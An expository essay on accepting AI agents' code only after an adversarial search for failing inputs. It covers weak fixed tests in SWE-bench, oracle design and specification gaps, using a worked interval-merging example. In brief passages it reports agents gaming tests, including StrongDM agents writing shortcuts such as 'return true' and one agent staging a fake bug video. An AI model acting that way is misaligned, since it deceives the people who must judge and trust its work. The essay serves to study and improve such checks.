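# Adversarial testing as the condition for accepting an AI agent's work

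## Accepting work only after trying to break it

Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make a piece of work fail. Engineers have used it for decades on compilers and processors, mostly to find faults before release. It can also be a condition for accepting work, and AI agents have made that use more urgent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input and submits a result, usually code, which is a candidate until someone accepts it.

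An agent's work is accepted only if a search with a set budget finds no valid input on which the work breaks its specification. The specification states what the work must do, whether in prose, documentation or executable form. The budget can be a number of inputs or hours of machine time, but it must be set before the search starts. The more familiar check is a suite of fixed tests, for which a programmer writes down particular inputs and their expected results in advance. The search is meant to find failures in cases the programmer didn't think of.

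### Why tests carry the decision

Software teams have traditionally had a second safeguard, code review, in which another programmer reads each proposed change (a "pull request") before it joins the codebase. Agents strain code review because they write faster than people read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated AI review rose from roughly 19% of pull requests to 84%. The proportion of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality,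 although that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of these, 56% thought keeping up with review had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% thought it had become easier. More developers also reported an increase in subtly incorrect code (40%) than a decrease (26%). Interviewees explained that such changes can pass their tests and still cause damage elsewhere. One recalled an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team discovered only after the change had gone in.

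Some teams have stopped reading the code altogether. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a rule at the software company StrongDM that humans must not review code. The team soon found that its agents took shortcuts, passing the tests without meeting the specification. For example, a function containing only "return true" will pass a narrow enough test. StrongDM responded by keeping many of its checks outside the codebase, where the agents could not rewrite them.

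The processor designer Centaur is an older precedent for working without routine review, relying instead on a search for bugs. Dan Luu recalls in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that about 1,000 machines there generated and ran tests around the clock for some 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers. About four-fifths of the machines worked on new tests, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. This is one engineer's recollection, and few software companies employ a tester for every developer. Still, Luu reports that the same approach has since worked on every kind of software that people said it would not suit.

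### Two faulty candidates

A small example shows how wrong work can pass a fixed test suite. Suppose an agent must write a program that takes a list of closed integer intervals and returns the shortest list of intervals, sorted by start, that covers exactly the same integers. "Closed" means that [1,3] contains both 1 and 3. Each interval's start is no larger than its end, and both are signed 32-bit integers, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The input list may be empty or unsorted.

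The word "shortest" has a consequence that is easy to overlook. The intervals [1,3] and [4,6] do not overlap, but no integer lies between 3 and 4, so the program must merge them into [1,6]. Every valid input has exactly one right answer, and a correct program can find it like this:

```
sort the intervals by start, then by end
merged = empty list
for each interval [s, e] in order:
    if merged is not empty and s <= last_end + 1:
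        last_end = max(last_end, e)
    else:
        append [s, e] to merged
```

The name `last_end` stands for the end of the last interval in `merged`.

Candidate A's merging line wrongly sets `last_end` to `e`, the end of the later interval, instead of to the larger of the two ends. Given [1,10] and [2,3], it returns [1,3] and loses the integers from 4 to 10.

Candidate B takes the larger end, so it handles that case, but it computes `last_end + 1` in 32-bit arithmetic. In many languages that sum silently wraps around, so 2,147,483,647 plus 1 becomes −2,147,483,648. Given [5, 2147483647] and [7, 9], candidate B checks whether 7 is at most −2,147,483,648, treats the intervals as separate, and returns both. It should return only the first interval, which contains the second.

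Now consider a fixed suite that a reasonable programmer might write for this task.

| What the test covers | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | no intervals | no intervals |
| Overlap | [1,3], [2,6] | [1,6] |
| Adjacent intervals | [1,3], [4,6] | [1,6] |
| Wrong order, with a gap | [8,10], [1,2] | [1,2], [8,10] |
| Chain of overlaps | [1,4], [3,7], [6,9] | [1,9] |

Both candidates pass all five tests. The suite is reasonably careful and includes the adjacent case, but whenever two intervals merge, the one that starts later also ends later, so candidate A's mistake doesn't affect the result. Candidate B's arithmetic also gives correct results here because no number in the tests is larger than 10.

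### The parts of a search

A tester is whatever searches for a failing input: a program, a language model or a person. An automated search needs a generator, the code that produces the inputs, and an oracle, the rule that decides whether the candidate's behaviour on a given input is acceptable. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim under test as

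∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here f is the program and X is the set of all possible inputs. The precondition pre(x) defines which inputs are valid, meaning the program is required to handle them. P is a property that must hold for every valid input, such as "the output covers the same integers as the input". The generator samples values of x, and the oracle checks P on each.

A counterexample is a valid input on which the candidate breaks the specification. If a merging program crashes on the interval [9,2], that input is not a counterexample, because the specification rules out intervals that start after they end. An oracle can also be too lenient. One that checked only whether the output was sorted would pass both faulty candidates on the inputs that break them.

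Testing can lead to a false acceptance, where a wrong candidate passes, or a false rejection, where a correct one fails. The five-test suite produces two false acceptances. A false rejection would happen here if the oracle's author forgot that intervals with adjacent integer endpoints should merge, and so expected [1,3] and [4,6] to stay separate.

Real checkers make both errors. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents build checkers from plain-language specifications in 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checkers missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct implementation on 15% to 27%. The agents got both sides right on only 45% to 63%. Ranking them by caught faults alone would have been misleading, because a useless checker that rejected everything would catch every fault. GPT-5.6-sol caught violations on more of the tasks than GLM-5.3, by eight percentage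 points, but it also raised false alarms on eight points more, and the two ended up about level.

### Four ways of searching

In property-based testing, the tester states properties the program should satisfy, and a library checks them on many randomly generated inputs. Claessen and Hughes set out this method for the programming language Haskell in *QuickCheck* (2000). Fuzzing runs a program on random or mutated inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Kim (2026), in *Happiness U-Curve*, classes these signs as weak oracles because a program can return a wrong answer without any of them. Differential testing gives the same inputs to two or more implementations of the same task and treats a disagreement as a suspected fault. In the newest method, a language model reads the work and proposes attacks on it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026)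 describes a version in which the model writes small scripts to attack an agent's code, a sandbox runs them, and a separate step judges the resulting behaviour.

These methods are easy to combine. A tester could generate lists with a property-based library, compare candidate B's output on them with that of a slow but simple merging program (differential testing), and ask a language model which endpoints need special attention.

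### What one failure proves, and what a clean search does not

A specification applies to every valid input, so a single wrong output shows that a program doesn't meet it. Candidate A gives the wrong output for the valid list [1,10], [2,3], so it fails the specification no matter how many other tests it passes. Passing those tests doesn't prove that it handles untested inputs correctly.

Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Dijkstra's example was a hardware multiplier at his university that took two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The interval task has far more possible inputs. There are about 2<sup>63</sup> valid intervals, so there are about 2<sup>126</sup> lists of just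 two intervals, and a machine that checked a billion lists a second would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> years to check them all.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the line's ramifications, notes an exception to it. If the set of inputs is small enough to try in full, testing does prove correctness on that set. With endpoints from 0 to 9, there are 55 intervals and 169,456 lists of at most three of them, all of which a computer can test in moments. Candidate A would fail on some, such as the list [0,2], [1,1]. Candidate B would pass every test because it has no fault in that range.

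Dijkstra concluded that a convincing case for correctness has to take the program's internal structure into account, which in practice means some form of proof. *Maestro* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents that write machine-checked proofs, also contrasts testing with proof, which has to cover every possible input. A proof is the stronger evidence when the work has a formal specification and justifies the effort. Adversarial testing is for the large share of work that doesn't meet both conditions.

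The word "falsification" for this kind of refutation comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, written in 1934, Karl Popper argued that no set of observations can establish a universal law, but a single observation can contradict one. He held that scientific method consists in exposing a theory to refutation "in every conceivable way". He called a theory that survives corroborated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that corroboration counts only when the prediction was risky, meaning that it might well have failed. Likewise in software, ten thousand random lists with endpoints between 0 and 100 test candidate A severely but cannot expose candidate B's fault, so passing them is no evidence that B is free of it. Acceptance, like corroboration, is provisional, because a user may later find a counterexample showing that the candidate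 was wrong all along.

In logic, a single counterexample refutes a claim, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in practice an apparent counterexample may come from a measurement error. Similarly, a software test can fail because of an invalid input, a mistaken oracle, or a misread specification. Luu reports that sorting real failures from false ones kept one or two engineers busy at Centaur.

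When an AI system reports a failure, the report needs checking too. Luu asked a coding agent to find the change that had introduced a bug and received a convincing video of the software working before the change and failing after it. A manual test showed that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser environment. *Maestro* avoids this problem by accepting a claim that something is false only when it comes with a proof that a computer can check. For ordinary code, the equivalent is to rerun the reported input on the actual candidate and check the output.

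Popper also saw that people can always rescue a refuted theory by changing a definition afterward, and he proposed to rule this out. Someone could defend Candidate B this way by saying that no real caller ever passes 2,147,483,647, so the input should not count. But the specification allowed every 32-bit integer, and narrowing it after the failure changes the task to fit the candidate. If the limit is sensible, as it may be, it belongs in the specification before the search begins, so that it applies to every candidate.

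## How often fixed tests accept wrong work

Two wrong programs passed the five interval tests, but an invented example can't show how often that happens in practice. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that scores agents on real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of the agents' patches (code changes) are public, so researchers can check whether the ones that passed were right.

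### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task in SWE-bench Verified begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers have since dealt with. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. One set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The other set, the regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

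The original benchmark had known flaws, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Most of the figures below are for that version. SWE-bench Pro, a later and harder benchmark, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

The developer who originally fixed the issue wrote the hidden tests to confirm their own patch, and had little reason to think about other patches people might submit. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to change how the function `escape()` formats its output. A second function, `urlize()`, has to undo that formatting, so the developer's patch updated both. One agent changed only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the developer's tests never ran `urlize()` on the new format.

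### Adding more tests

Fixed tests were accepting wrong code before SWE-bench existed. In 2023 Liu, Xia and colleagues released EvalPlus, which extended the tests for two benchmarks of short Python functions and gave one of them, HumanEval, 80 times as many. According to Li and colleagues, pass rates dropped by 15–20%. Tests are easier to extend for short functions, though. EvalPlus had a reference solution to supply the expected outputs and explicit preconditions to filter out invalid inputs. In a large codebase it is harder even to work out where a new test should go.

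In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write extra tests for each SWE-bench task. They ran these on the human patch and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the human one, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests, 92 were wrong.

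One of the tasks was to make the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The original test had missing values in both. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists no longer had the same length. A new test with a missing value only in x exposed the flaw.

The team also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results. It searches the printed test log for text patterns, and these often misread the log. When the entry for one Django test ran over two lines, for instance, the parser recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. A corrected parser changed the lists of tests that patches must pass in 271 of the 500 tasks. It also showed that 79 patches in Verified with a recorded pass had failed, nearly as many as the new tests caught. An adversarial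 search also needs a program to collect its results, and better inputs won't help if that program records a crashed test as a pass.

### SWE-ABS

UTBoost's figures are small partly because its extra tests did not target any known weakness. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the weaknesses first, in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests never run. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiment, reads the issue, the human patch and its tests, and writes a broader set of tests. It then reviews the new tests and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the human patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which nearby lines affect the patched lines or depend on them. The model then writes tests to cover any of these lines that no test runs yet.

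A test can run a line of code without checking its result, so the second stage looks for wrong patches that would still pass. The model writes mutants, which here are versions of the human patch with a subtle fault. In one example from Astropy, an astronomy library, a file format uses "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case to mark a missing value. The human patch converts the text to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no", so it fails on "No", which none of the existing tests covered. The model then writes a test that the human patch passes and the mutant fails.

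The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Twenty-five of the rejected patches came from a single Django task, which involved starting the PostgreSQL database client with Python's `subprocess.run` and passing the password in an environment variable. Environment variables have to be strings, so the human patch converts the password with `str()`. The 25 patches left out the conversion, so they passed the original test, which used only the password "secret", but failed a new test with a numeric password.

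The team also measured how much each step contributed:

| Tests in use | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's initial tests | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 of 500 | 11.3 points |
| With tests aimed at mutants as well | 251 of 500 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from asking a capable model for more tests while showing it the human patch. Writing tests to cover unexecuted lines added little, and using mutants added considerably more. Scores also fell on SWE-bench Pro, by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks. Pro is much harder for agents, but its tests are apparently no better than Verified's at catching wrong patches.

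### Were the rejected patches really wrong?

A fall in scores after tests are added does not prove that the original tests accepted wrong work. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of 39 sources, that adding tests can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. Scores can therefore also fall because the new tests are bad and reject correct patches.

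Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks where some tests were too closely tied to the human patch. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary values. The human patch fixed the crash and also happened to cut the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test then required that limit, although the issue set none. The team revised or removed such tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. A safer figure, which leaves out the 53 tasks altogether, is 1,683 rejections, or about 15% of the passing patches.

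The paper describes the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The latter would be more useful to readers, but it remains unknown.

Some of the labels behind the tests also came from language models. Three models voted on whether each mutant was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved the same as the human patch. On a random sample of 100 mutants, their votes on behavior matched human judgments 98% of the time. The votes determined which mutants the new tests had to reject, but whether an agent's patch was wrong still depended on running the tests.

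Careless voting is probably a minor problem, then. A bigger one is that the vote compares mutants with the human patch, and a patch can behave differently from the human one and still do what the issue requires. The models were told to discard some such cases, for example when a mutant only changed a parameter whose value the issue left open. But the password example is still debatable, because the issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. If Django needs to support only text passwords, those 25 patches were correct. The paper's manual study of 100 rejected patches doesn't settle this, because it sorted them by type of error (47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes, for example) and had no category for correct patches.

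Li and colleagues used a similar method with a stricter filter that also required each new test to give the same result when they rewrote the code without changing its behavior. In 77% of Verified tasks, at least one altered version of the human patch passed the original tests. Yet the new tests lowered the scores of the top ten agents by only 4.2% to 9.0%. The stricter filter may have let more wrong patches through, so the true figure could be higher. Still, both teams found the original tests weak, and the estimate of one wrong patch in five looks like the high end.

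Other estimates are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches by an early agent, in which 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. In the PatchDiff study, 68 of 877 passing patches (7.8%) failed when the researchers ran each project's full test suite. Wu and colleagues advise against averaging such figures because the agents, tasks and definitions of "wrong" differ.

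The detection rate, the share of wrong patches that the tests catch, is more useful for a search that is supposed to improve on fixed tests. The SWE-ABS counts give a rough estimate. Thirty agents on 500 tasks made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, and the 2,184 patches rejected later were the only wrong ones that had passed, the original tests caught 3,959 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 64%. With the safer count of 1,683 later rejections, the figure is 70%. Both figures would be lower if some of the failing patches were correct or if the new tests missed some faults.

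SWE-ABS also had the advantage of taking its expected results from a finished human patch, which someone deciding whether to accept new work rarely has.

Human reviewers are stricter still. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had actually merged, but after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected AI patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others had only poor style, which a search for failing inputs would not detect.

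### Correct work that fails the tests

Fixed tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these tasks to have serious flaws in the tests or the task description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests for pylint, a code checker, imports a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch without a function of that name fails immediately.

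In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the task description didn't mention. One developer's change to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three issues, and its tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so the rate for all of Verified is at least about 16%.

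A model can also pass such tests from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly call for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, while others had tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

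In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests in both benchmarks. Their method flagged a task when two language models, given its description and tests, both judged that some reasonable correct patch would fail. Among tasks whose tests were already known to be overly strict or sound, it flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro.

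The researchers then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test can also let wrong work through. When the researchers made the model loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed there passed. METR's reviewers found far fewer unfair rejections. A valid patch failed the tests on only one of 27 issues, but that sample was small.

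VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve had a language model judge agents' patches on 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. Datacurve estimated that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, so its figures deserve some caution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) also assesses test suites on both accepting correct patches and rejecting incorrect ones.

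On Verified, the two errors are of similar size for the leading agents. The SWE-ABS tests lower these agents' scores by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu estimate that counting the patches that pass the looser tests would raise scores by 6.6 to 12 points. The errors may therefore partly cancel out in a benchmark score, but not when someone has to accept or reject a single patch. Adding adversarial tests can reduce false acceptances, but correct patches that fail the fixed tests will still be rejected. If the new tests require more than the specification does, they will reject additional correct patches.

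## Deciding what counts as a failure

A search can find only failures that its oracle can detect. A tester could run candidate A on [1,10], [2,3], get back [1,3], and record a pass if nothing in the test compares that output with what the specification requires. The tester therefore has to choose the oracle before deciding how to generate inputs.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests miss faults because of a bad oracle. The researchers collected faulty programs written by five language models and kept 6,066 whose faults were hard to expose. They had a model generate tests for each program. A test triggered a fault if the faulty program's output differed from a correct program's, and detected it only if the test also failed. On average, the test suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending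 on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. The inputs often triggered the fault, but the expected results were wrong or missing.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of this problem, compares a real oracle D with an imaginary one, G, that is always right. D is sound if it accepts only correct behavior (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and complete if it accepts all correct behavior (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An unsound oracle can cause false acceptances, and an incomplete one can cause false rejections. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) swaps the two terms, so it helps to check how a paper defines them.

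### From crash checks to full models

The oracle that takes the least work is the weak one that fuzzers use, which checks only for crashes, hangs and memory errors. It works on almost any program because it needs no knowledge of the program's purpose, but both faulty candidates would pass it. Naziri and colleagues reported 180 bugs that model-written tests had found in compilers, databases and other large programs. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results.

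A stronger oracle checks whether the result of one call meets a stated condition. For the interval task, one condition is that the output is sorted and its intervals are disjoint. Candidate A's output, [1,3], meets this condition. A second condition is that the output covers the same integers as the input. [1,3] fails it because the integers from 4 to 10 are missing.

The second condition is not enough on its own. Given [5, 2147483647] and [7, 9], candidate B returns both intervals, which cover exactly the right integers but overlap. This output fails only the first condition. Each condition is a partial property, meaning that some wrong outputs satisfy it. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

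Even together they are not quite enough, because they accept [1,3], [4,6] where the specification requires [1,6]. A full property, which only correct outputs satisfy, also has to require a gap between neighboring intervals:

```
accept(input, output):
    every output interval has start <= end
    every output interval after the first has start >= previous_end + 2
    for each p that is a start, or an end plus 1, in either list:
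        p is in some input interval
            if and only if p is in some output interval
```

The last check doesn't need to try every integer, since a list's coverage can change only at a start or just after an end. The oracle never merges anything, so it is unlikely to repeat a mistake in the merging code. It can still make candidate B's mistake, though. If it computed `previous_end + 2` in 32-bit arithmetic, the sum would wrap around and the oracle would accept B's output, so it should use 64-bit numbers.

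A property that covers only part of the correct behavior is easy to mistake for one that covers all of it. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on under-specified software, illustrates property-based testing with a sorting test that checks only that the output is in order. A sorting function that discarded all its input and returned an empty list would pass this test.

Round trips are another common oracle. The tester applies an operation, then its inverse, and checks that the original value comes back, as when a program saves a file and reloads it. This requires an operation that can be undone, which rules out merging intervals, because many different inputs give the same output. Round trips also miss mistakes that cancel out. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) gives the example of reversing a list twice, which should restore it, but a "reverse" function that does nothing also passes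 that test.

When the right answer is hard to state, the tester can still check whether the results of two runs relate as they should. The expected relation is called a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes e<sup>x</sup>, whose results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1. They also describe work that tested Google and Yahoo! by checking whether search results were consistent with one another. For intervals, adding one that lies inside an existing interval should not change the result. Candidate A returns [1,10] when given [1,10] alone, but [1,3] once [2,3] is added, so it fails. Candidate B also fails this check, on the input it gets wrong.

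Other relations are much weaker. Merging the output a second time should change nothing, but both faulty outputs pass that check. Subtracting 1 from every input endpoint should subtract 1 from every output endpoint, and this check exposes candidate B but not candidate A. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies all three relations.

Differential testing needs no list of properties, but it needs a second, independently written program for the same task. If both programs add 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, they will agree on the wrong answer when the sum overflows. When the programs disagree, someone still has to work out which is wrong, or whether the specification allows both results.

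The strongest oracle here is a full executable model, a simple program that computes the required result for every input in scope. It can be slow because it is used only for testing. For intervals, the model could keep an array with one cell per integer, mark the cells that the input covers, and return each unbroken run of marked cells as an interval. An array for 0 to 100 is enough to expose candidate A. To expose candidate B, the tester would move the array to the top of the 32-bit range.

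Naziri and colleagues describe a larger example, a test of a program that lists when a scheduled job will run. A coding agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual page and compared the program against it. In the day-of-week field, `*/2` means every second day starting from Sunday, so the job should never run on a Monday, but the program listed midnight on a Monday.

This is how the oracles judge the two faulty candidates:

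| Oracle | Candidate A on [1,10], [2,3] | Candidate B on [5, 2147483647], [7, 9] |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | accepts | accepts |
| Sorted and disjoint | accepts | rejects |
| Covers the same integers | rejects | accepts |
| Merging the output again changes nothing | accepts | accepts |
| Moving all endpoints down by 1 moves the output | accepts | rejects |
| Adding the second, inner interval changes nothing | rejects | rejects |
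| Correct second implementation or full model | rejects | rejects |

Hughes compared several of these approaches on eight faulty versions of a search tree, a data structure that stores values under sorted keys. Properties that checked only whether the tree was well formed missed five of the faults. Conditions on single calls, metamorphic relations and comparisons with a model each caught all eight, provided the tester used enough of them. Model-based properties exposed faults fastest, after about 6 random tests on average, compared with 56 for metamorphic properties and 77 for conditions on single calls. This was a small example with planted faults, so the exact numbers may not apply to other programs.

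Hughes warns that in complicated cases a model may resemble the real code too closely. Strong properties take some debugging. Hughes first wrote that the order of two insertions into the tree should not matter. Correct code failed this property when both insertions used the same key, because the later value replaces the earlier one. Correct code also failed the corrected property, because two trees with the same contents can have different shapes. As an acceptance rule, either version would have rejected correct work.

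### Valid and invalid inputs

Invalid inputs also cause false alarms, especially when the oracle checks only for crashes. Kim notes that fuzzers cannot distinguish ill-formed inputs from incorrect outputs, and that most of the errors they report come from the programs' own input checks. A precondition defines which inputs are valid, so the tester can exclude the rest.

The generator must produce only inputs that meet the precondition, and this needs its own test. One of Hughes's planted faults made the insert function store duplicate keys. The generator built its trees by calling that function, so it produced invalid trees, and tests of the delete and union functions failed even though neither had a fault. Acceptance tests are safer if they don't build inputs with the candidate's own code.

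A precondition can also exclude too much. Hughes simplified some properties by requiring the two keys to differ, but the simplified properties did not detect faults that appeared only when the keys were equal. Likewise, a tester who left out nested intervals because they were awkward would accept candidate A.

Using the program under test to determine which inputs are valid is riskier still. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, one test of the PostgreSQL database discarded every query the server rejected, so it could not detect when the server wrongly rejected a valid query. An interval program that returned an error whenever it received 2,147,483,647 would pass such a test. The tester should determine validity from the specification and treat an unexpected rejection as a failure.

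Some specifications require a program to reject invalid input. The interval specification rules out [9,2] but does not define what should happen if a caller passes it anyway. If it required an error whenever an interval starts after it ends, the tester would have to include [9,2] and check for the error. A candidate that returned an empty list without reporting an error would be wrong. Such requirements matter most in code that receives untrusted data, such as a login page or a file parser.

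A program must process some inputs and refuse others, and its specification sets no requirement for the rest. The search for failures should exclude that last group. The C and C++ standards, for instance, allow any result from programs with what they call undefined behavior, so testing a compiler on such programs would prove nothing about the compiler.

### Where properties should come from

Properties should come from the requirements and the documentation. If a tester derives them from the candidate's code, the tester will repeat the candidate's mistakes. Someone who studied candidate A's merging line might conclude that a merged interval ends where the later interval ends, and write a test that expects [1,3].

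Language models often treat what code does as what it should do. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that models became worse at recognizing correct assertions when they were shown faulty code. In one case, a faulty method returned −2 instead of the largest possible integer, and the model rejected the correct assertion, explaining that the method was "expected to return -2". Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests generated after faulty code detected only 14% of faults. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put the figure at 25% without the influence of faulty code.

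Charoosaei and colleagues also followed such tests through later code changes. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three scientific and data-analysis projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several further changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced it. If a team adds such tests to its acceptance check, the faulty candidate will pass and the agent's corrected version will then fail.

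Many test-generation tools make this worse by keeping a new test only if it passes on the current code, which discards the tests that would have revealed a fault. To count any fault-revealing tests, Charoosaei and colleagues had to keep some failing tests that these tools would normally throw away.

Hiding the code from the model helps only to a degree. Hamidi and colleagues took inputs that already triggered a fault and had a model write the expected results from the task description alone. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. A perfect oracle would have caught every fault, since all the inputs produced visibly wrong results. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), a smaller study of ten real bugs, found that oracles written without access to the code agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program.

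A model may be better at checking a solution than at writing one. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) reports 87.0% accuracy for verification and 63.0% for code generation. Its method derives general properties from the problem statement instead of predicting exact outputs, which stops the model from repeating the reasoning behind its own wrong answer.

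The candidate's code is still useful for choosing inputs. For example, a tester who sees `last_end + 1` in candidate B should consider trying the largest possible endpoint. The specification then determines what the program should return.

When the agent is changing existing software, the old version is another source of expected behavior. Barr and colleagues suggest using the new requirements as the oracle for behavior the change is meant to alter, and the old version as the oracle for everything else. This method is only as reliable as the old version, and it requires knowing which behavior is meant to change. Documentation is also an imperfect source because it is often incomplete and goes out of date.

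### When the specification is silent

The search will eventually reach a case that the specification doesn't settle. For example, the interval specification leaves open whether the program may reorder the caller's list while sorting it. Reordering won't matter to some callers but will scramble other callers' data. A tester who assumes an answer may reject correct work, as may have happened with the 25 Django patches that failed on a numeric password.

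When it is unclear what counts as a failure, the best response is to ask whoever requested the work. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which chooses such questions automatically. It has a language model write several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. The user can answer "yes", "no" or "undefined". If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The tasks were small benchmark problems, and Lahiri acknowledges that generating many alternative programs becomes expensive for larger ones.

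If nobody is available to clarify an ambiguous requirement, the tester can choose a reasonable interpretation and record it in the specification, where the agent can also see it. Recording also matters when someone does clarify the requirement, because otherwise the next tester may guess differently.

The remaining option is to treat the case as out of scope, though the tester may still be able to use the input. If the specification doesn't state whether the program may reorder the caller's list, for example, the oracle can check the returned intervals without checking that list. The tester should drop an input altogether only when no result for it could count as wrong.

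### Turning intent into checks

Lahiri calls the wider task intent formalization, which means automatically translating what a user informally wants into statements a computer can check. A program asked to "remove duplicates" from [1,2,3,2,4] could reasonably return [1,2,3,4] or [1,3,4]. A model will usually pick one without mentioning the other, and the code will look fine either way.

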